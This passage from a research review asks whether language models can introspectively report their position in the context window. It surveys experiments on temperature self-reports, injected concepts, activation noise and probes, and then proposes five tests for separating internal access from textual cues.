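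Lindsey's experiments use questions that need a further step of reasoning, so that the model's internal state can't directly determine the answer, though they don't directly demonstrate metacognitive representation. An experimenter could do the same for position by telling the model to answer "red" if it is past 50,000 tokens and "blue" if it isn't. A tendency to write large numbers wouldn't be enough to produce the right colour.

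### The dispute over temperature

In *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, Iulia Comșa and Murray Shanahan count a report as introspective if it accurately describes an internal state and a causal process links the state to the report. Their standard is weaker than Lindsey's because it allows the link to run through text that the model has written.

Comșa and Shanahan give an example in which Gemini Pro 1.0 wrote a sentence about elephants and then judged whether its own temperature, the setting for randomness, was high or low. At 0.5, on a scale from 0 to 2, the model wrote that elephants are the largest land animals on Earth, described the sentence as simple and factual, and answered "LOW". At 1.5, it wrote about hordes stampeding "for love hidden in quivering scents" and answered "HIGH". The temperature shaped the sentence, and the model reached its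 answer by reasoning about the sentence. Comșa and Shanahan offer these cases as illustrations and didn't measure how often the model was right.

Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, object that this standard is too easy to meet. Suppose an experimenter takes a sleeping person's temperature and shows them the thermometer when they wake up. The person can correctly say whether they have a fever, and their body temperature did cause the answer, but they have only read an instrument. Song and colleagues therefore require privileged access, meaning that the process behind a report must be more reliable than any process an outsider could use with the same amount of computation or less.

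Researchers tested in two studies whether four GPT and Gemini models could report their own sampling temperature. In the first, they asked the models for a factual sentence, a crazy sentence or a sentence of any kind, at temperatures from 0 to 2. The models nearly always reported a high temperature after writing a crazy sentence and a low one after a factual sentence, whatever the real setting was. In the second, a model that judged a sentence it had just written did no better than a different model that saw the same sentence and a description of the request, and neither did better than guessing.

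The result for crazy and factual sentences is more damaging because it shows what the models were responding to. The comparison between models is less informative because, if nobody can tell the temperature from one sentence, an advantage has little room to show up. The model also had no internal record of the temperature, which is applied only after the model has scored the possible next tokens. Context position is a fairer test because hidden states vary with it.

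### Both standards applied to context position

The lighter standard would accept almost any correct report of the number of tokens used. If a model reports a high number because it judges that the text is long, the token count has helped cause the report. The same is true if the model copies a token-budget signal, where the harness measures the count as a thermometer measures temperature. One could reply that the length of a transcript isn't an internal state, since Comșa and Shanahan use "internal" for processes hidden from the user, and a user can see much of the transcript.

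The stricter standard has the opposite problem, since it seems to rule out every report of the token count. Anyone with the text and the right tokenizer can count the tokens exactly, using a tiny fraction of the computation needed to run the model, so even a model that was always right could only match that accuracy.

However, the hidden states may represent the count wrongly. For example, a model might have read 80,000 tokens while its hidden states represent about 60,000. An outsider can get the correct count from the tokenizer but would need a trained probe to discover the error. If the model answers 60,000 because of what its hidden states represent, its answer is the kind of report that Song and colleagues accept as introspection. This wrong answer would be better evidence of internal access than a correct one. A test should therefore check whether the stated number follows the internal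 one when the text gives no reason for it to.

The context limit fails under both standards, because without a signal it has no effect on the answer.

### Reports of injected concepts

The best-known experiments on models' reports of their internal states change those states artificially. Lindsey told Claude models that a researcher might inject "thoughts" into them, then asked whether they detected one and what it was about. To make an injection for a word such as "bread", Lindsey recorded the model's activations for the prompt "Tell me about bread", subtracted the average for other words, and added the difference to the hidden states during the test. At the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 detected the injection and named the concept in about 20% of trials. It reported no injections in 100 trials without one. In the successful cases it reported the injection before mentioning the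 word, so it couldn't have inferred the injection from its own output.

The ability depended heavily on the question. When Lindsey did not explain the experiment and instead asked whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, only 2 of 50 responses suggested awareness of the injected concept.

Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated the experiment with 821 concepts on two large open models. Detection was much more common than correct naming:

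| Rate at the best layer for each measure | Qwen3-235B | Llama 3.1 405B |
|---|---|---|
| Reported an injection | 53.9% | 31.7% |
| Named the right concept | 13.9% | 12.9% |

When Qwen named a wrong concept, it said "apple" 74.8% of the time. Its wrong guesses came early in the response, about 12 words in, while correct ones tended to come later. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models can detect that something is unusual but can't reliably identify it, and then fill in a common, concrete word. They still regard the detection as introspection.

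The stock token counts in the test by Shao and colleagues look similar to "apple". A model might register that its context is long without having access to how long it is, and fill in a familiar figure such as 9,800. This is only an analogy, since a model that registers nothing about its context's length could give the same figure.

Yes-or-no questions have a further weakness, which is that an injection can make a model more likely to answer yes in general, according to *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026). Lindsey found no such shift on unrelated questions. Lederman and Mahowald found little on simple questions, but more when the question resembled the one about an injected thought. At one of the settings they trusted most, Qwen answered yes in 29% of trials when asked whether it felt as though it had hands, though it answered yes more often when asked about an injected thought.

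### Is it introspection or a sense that something is odd?

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, argue that even a genuine detection can mean less than it appears to. In Lindsey's design, an injection is the only unusual event, so "someone changed my activations" and "something is odd here" are true on exactly the same trials. They added trials in which the prompt told the model it was obsessed with a concept, but its activations were not changed.

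Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-32B, which had reproduced the basic pattern in Lindsey's results, also often reported an injection on the new trials. When the experimenters added a third option, that someone had manipulated the prompt, the models still couldn't reliably tell the two kinds of interference apart. Singh and colleagues conclude that this kind of success doesn't establish introspection, but not that models lack it.

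They also re-examined experiments in which models learned, from examples in the prompt, to predict labels that researchers had computed from the models' own hidden states. Simple classifiers given only the words' initial embeddings matched or beat the models. When the experimenters derived the labels from randomly relabelled data, so that the labels no longer matched the text's meaning, Llama's accuracy fell close to that of always giving the most common answer.

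This second criticism applies to context position. The text alone determines the correct answer, so answering correctly does not show that a model is reporting its hidden states, even though a probe can read position from them.

### Noise, and where it was

Another drawback of injected concepts is that they push the model to talk about the concept. Fornasiere, Bronzi and colleagues (2026), in *Language models recognize dropout and Gaussian noise applied to their activations*, avoided this by using disturbances with no meaning. For one sentence in the prompt, they either applied dropout, which sets a random share of the activations to zero and scales up the rest, or added random noise to them.

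Eight open models with 8 to 36 billion parameters could all tell which of two sentences the experimenters had disturbed. Each reached about 80% accuracy or more at suitable strengths of disturbance, and most reached 100%. Over a range of strengths, they could still answer an easy question about which sentence was on a certain topic, so they weren't simply drawn to the disturbed sentence. When the prompt contained only one sentence, no model reported a disturbance in more than 12.6% of undisturbed cases. At the top of the strength range, most models reported dropout at least 66% of the time and noise at least 95.9%.

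Naming the disturbance was harder. Qwen3-32B and Qwen3.8-27B did better as the disturbance got stronger, but their accuracy depended heavily on the labels offered. When asked to choose between "dropout" and "noise", Qwen3-32B nearly always chose "dropout", and it recognised even the strongest noise only 14.5% of the time. When the options were "masking" and "jitter", it identified noise in 86.7% of cases. None of 50 unrelated pairs of labels produced the same pattern, so the meaning of the words seems to have affected the answers. Fornasiere and colleagues say they don't know how the models connect the disturbance to the word.

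Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, traced part of the mechanism in a related task. The prompt listed ten labelled words. The experimenters injected a concept at one of them or at none, and the model had to give the label or answer "none". They read the answer from the scores for the first output token, so the model had no output of its own to learn from. The table averages six ways of labelling the list:

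| Model | Right label after an injection | "None" without an injection |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 54.5% | 89.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 44.3% | 62.8% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 66.0% | 87.8% |

Guessing among the ten labels would be right 10% of the time. However, Zou and colleagues tested only concepts that had worked well in earlier trials, so the figures overstate how well the models would do on concepts in general. Llama's performance also depended on the format. When the labels were digits in random order, it correctly answered "none" in only 13% of trials without an injection.

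The reports depended mostly on two groups of attention heads. In the middle layers, 32 "gate heads" influenced whether the model reported an injection, and one or two "router heads" in a later layer helped select which word it named. When the experimenters gave the gate heads activity from an injection at one word and the router heads activity from an injection at another, the models named the router heads' word in about 38% to 40% of trials and the gate heads' word in 3% to 5%. This is good evidence that the reports were grounded in the model's internal state, because changing the internal signal changed the report while the text stayed the same. Zou and colleagues also reject part of the criticism by Singh and colleagues, arguing that noticing an anomaly is introspective if its cause is internal and the answer isn't just a direct translation of the change.

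None of this is the same as reporting a position in the context window. If the model answers "6", it is giving a label printed in the prompt, and that answer would still be correct if the list began 50,000 tokens later. The router heads seem to find the place by attending to the token just after the disturbed word, which doesn't require counting the preceding text.

*A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (Rubin, Timmel and colleagues, 2026) gives another reason not to read too much into success at locating a disturbance. The researchers disturbed one of nine sentences and compared how often OLMo 3 32B and a linear probe on its hidden states found it. Early in training, after 8.4 billion tokens, the probe found the sentence 98.3% of the time while the model was still guessing. In the finished base model, the probe found it 99.1% of the time and the model 89.6%. Even before training,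 the probe was right 37.2% of the time.

Rubin and colleagues conclude that the disturbance leaves an obvious trace, so a model can learn to report it without any general ability to inspect its own computation. For a long period the probe succeeded while the model failed, which is a reason for caution about other probe results, such as those of Merzouk and colleagues on remaining output length.

### Does the lack of a human precedent rule out mimicry?

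Comșa and Shanahan chose sampling temperature partly because people have nothing like it. A model can describe how it wrote a poem by imitating what poets say about their work, but there are no human accounts of having a sampling temperature. Context position seems a good choice for the same reason.

The argument rules out only one kind of imitation. Comșa and Shanahan themselves think training data probably include explanations of temperature and samples of high- and low-temperature text. In the studies by Song and colleagues, models drew on that knowledge when asked about a state with no human precedent. They answered from a general idea of what high-temperature writing looks like and were often wrong.

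Text about context windows is now common too. *An Application of Large Language Models to Coding Negotiation Transcripts* (2024) tabulates limits of 100,000 tokens for Claude 1, 200,000 for Claude 2 and 128,000 for GPT-4, with equivalent word counts. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* explains that details can fade or seem forgotten as the context grows. Anthropic's documentation has included the exact format of its running token count, and published transcripts show agents discussing their limits.

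A model trained on such material could state that it has used three quarters of its 200,000 tokens and that its memory of the early messages is fading, without measuring either. It could also learn mistakes from it. The negotiation study claims that a model forgets the whole session when it exceeds its limit, but harnesses usually drop or summarise only part of the history.

However, a model's report can still count as evidence if the model learned the vocabulary from text. The models that recognised dropout presumably learned the word that way too, but they couldn't have learned from training text which disturbance the experimenters were applying at that moment. Likewise, a model can't learn from any document how many tokens the present conversation contains. So the evidence has to come from how the stated number changes between conversations, not from how fluent the report is.

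### Five tests

The table gives the expected results of five tests under four explanations of a model's estimate. "Learned figure" means that the model gives a familiar number from its training regardless of the context. The tests are proposals, though researchers have run parts of some.

| Test | Internal position | Visible cues | Supplied count | Learned figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal token counts, different apparent lengths | Same estimate | Higher estimate for text that looks longer | No count to use | Same estimate |
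| False token count | Estimate stays near the truth | Estimate stays near the truth | Estimate follows the false count | Estimate doesn't change |
| One prompt, two undisclosed limits | No difference | No difference | Difference only if software reveals the limit | No difference |
| Another model guesses from the same text | Errors match the model's own hidden states | Similar accuracy | Both copy the count | Both give familiar figures |
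| Altered positional vectors | Estimate moves | No change | No change | No change |

### Varying the text and the stated count

An experimenter could vary how long a text looks while keeping its token count fixed. Tokenizers split unusual strings into more pieces, so 10,000 tokens of plain English fill many more lines than 10,000 tokens of random letters. The experimenter could also divide the same number of tokens into 4 long messages or 200 short ones, or add misleading page numbers. Running every version at both 40,000 and 80,000 tokens would show whether a model is repeating a figure it learned in training, because that figure would stay the same at both lengths.

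If the number of messages changed the model's estimate, the model would probably be relying on cues. If it didn't, that still wouldn't establish internal access, because a model relying on cues might correct for the format. Internal access could also be mistaken for inference from cues, because the content of the text could distort the internal record, and an accurate report of that record would include the distortion. A probe on the same hidden states could help tell these cases apart by showing whether the internal record had the same distortion as the estimate.

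A false token-budget signal would test whether a model copies the number it receives. The token-count hints in *Context Language Models* would be easy to adapt for this. Suppose a note halfway through an 80,000-token input gives the count so far as 20,000 instead of 40,000. Asked for the total length, a model would answer 40,000 if it doubles the hint, 60,000 if it adds a good estimate of the text after the note, and 80,000 if it ignores the hint and judges the whole context accurately.

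Zavidnyi and colleagues ran a similar experiment, but measured how long the models reasoned rather than what they said about it. They told Qwen3.5-4B that it had a budget of 16,000 tokens when it had 64,000. The original model averaged 23,400 tokens, well past the stated budget. A version trained with that cue shortened its reasoning from 10,600 tokens to 9,300, and its accuracy fell from 65.0% to 59.4%. A false budget can therefore change behaviour slightly, at least after training, but it doesn't give precise control.

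A model that repeats a false count might still have an internal record of its position, just as people often trust a clock over their own sense of time. The experimenter should also ask whether the supplied count seems right, and increase the error until the model objects. An objection would show that the model had another source of information about its position, though that source could be the visible text.

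### One prompt under two undisclosed limits

An experimenter can send the same prompt to a model served with two different context limits and ask how much room is left. If nothing reveals the limit, the answers should have the same distribution, regardless of how much access the model has to its position.

The test can reveal leaks. If the answers differ systematically over many repetitions, the serving software has probably added text that states the limit, or changed the model's arithmetic to support longer inputs. Something similar may have happened when Cognition switched Devin to the larger window and the rushing stopped. Experimenters should run the test before they interpret any answer about remaining context.

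They should also ask the question well before either limit takes effect. In some runs, Nabi and colleagues enforced a token cap without telling the agent, and it repaired fewer programs. But cutting work short lowers the success rate whether or not the agent detects the cap, so their result can't show whether it did.

### An outside observer with the same text

Comparing a model with an outside observer is the natural way to apply the privileged-access standard. This would be easy with the token-counting prompt that Igbinedion and colleagues used, because any other model could receive the same prompt and finished solution. If a second model did equally well, the first would have shown only that it can judge the length of a document.

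The comparison is flawed for a whole context, though, because an observer that reads an 80,000-token transcript is then about 80,000 tokens into its own context. If models have access to their own position, the observer could use its own as a substitute, and both models would do equally well. A tie therefore wouldn't show whether either model had internal access.

A method from a study of grammar suggests a way around this. Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, asked 21 open models which sentences were grammatical. They then checked whether a model's answers matched its own probabilities for the sentences better than those of a very similar model, such as one trained from a different random start. They found no such advantage.

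For context position, the experimenter would train a probe for each of two similar models and compare the probes' errors. On one 80,000-token text, the first model's probe might read 74,000 and the second's 85,000. On another text, the errors might be reversed. If the first model's stated estimates follow its own probe's readings more closely than the second probe's, it may well be using its internal record. If they follow both equally well, the estimates probably come from features of the text that affect both models alike.

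### Changing the internal record

The most direct test changes the model's internal record without changing the text. Gurnee and colleagues did this for line length in Claude 3.5 Haiku. An experimenter could do the same for context position by subtracting the positional vector for position 20,000 from the hidden states and adding the one for position 60,000.

A model that reads its position from these vectors should raise its estimate from about 20,000 towards 60,000. Swapping in the vector for 40,000 should raise it about half as much, and a random vector of the same size should have no consistent effect. The swap might only make large numbers more likely, which would be a numerical version of Lindsey's "love" example. To check for this, the experimenter should also ask an unrelated question whose answer is a large number, such as the population of a town.

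If the edit didn't change the model's estimate, the result would be harder to interpret. The model might have recovered its true position by attending to earlier tokens that the experimenter hadn't edited, or it might store position in directions that the average misses.

In models that use RoPE, raising every token's position number by the same amount has no effect, so the seemingly simpler approach of changing these numbers would have to change them by different amounts. *A Measure-Theoretic Analysis of Reasoning in Transformers* (2026) confirms this lack of effect for 21 models with RoPE or another relative encoding. At 32-bit precision, uniform shifts changed 40 of 948,000 answers to ordinary tasks. A uniform shift would make a good control because it should leave the length estimate unchanged.

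*Shuffle the Context* (2026) describes a more useful change, which opens a gap in the position numbers. For example, the first 10,000 tokens could keep their numbers while every later token's number went up by 30,000. The later tokens would appear further from the start, but each would still attend to the same number of earlier tokens. If the model's estimate rose, the model would be using the distance to the start of the text. If the estimate didn't change, the model might still be using how attention spreads over more tokens as a text gets longer. The paper uses these gaps to train models on long contexts and doesn't ask the models about length.

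A gap could also make the model perform worse in general. One control condition in the measure-theoretic study altered the distances between tokens, and accuracy changed by up to 44 percentage points. The experimenter would need to check that the model could still answer ordinary questions about the text.

If the estimate moved as predicted and the controls gave the expected results, the model's report would meet Lindsey's grounding and internality criteria. It still might not satisfy Singh and colleagues, who also require what they call second-order computation, in which the model represents something about its own representations. A model classifying a review's sentiment also uses its hidden states, but this is not usually called introspection, and a circuit that turned position into a number word could be just as simple. The distinction would make no practical difference to an agent managing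 its context window.

Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, offer a way to examine more closely what causes a model's self-reports. They trained Qwen3-32B to make choices for 100 fictional characters, each with hidden preferences, such as how much noise and price matter in a washing machine. In a separate context, they asked the model to state those preferences. Early in training, its choices correlated with the hidden preferences at 0.82, but its stated preferences correlated with its choices at only 0.25. Later, these correlations rose to 0.92 and 0.83, although the training never included self-reports.

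In a further experiment, Atkinson and colleagues trained 32 pairs of models, each with one accurate and one inaccurate reporter. They measured which components mattered for choosing and which for reporting. The similarity between the two averaged 0.34 in the accurate reporters and 0.08 in the inaccurate ones, where 1 is a perfect match. The accurate reporters seem to have used more of the same components for both tasks.

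A comparison like this for context position would need a model that acts on its position as well as reporting it. One could train a model to change the format of its answers after 30,000 tokens, vary the text so that only position predicted the change, and never ask it for a token count during training. If the model could then state its position, and the same components drove both the format change and the stated number, the report would probably come from access to internal position rather than inference from cues.
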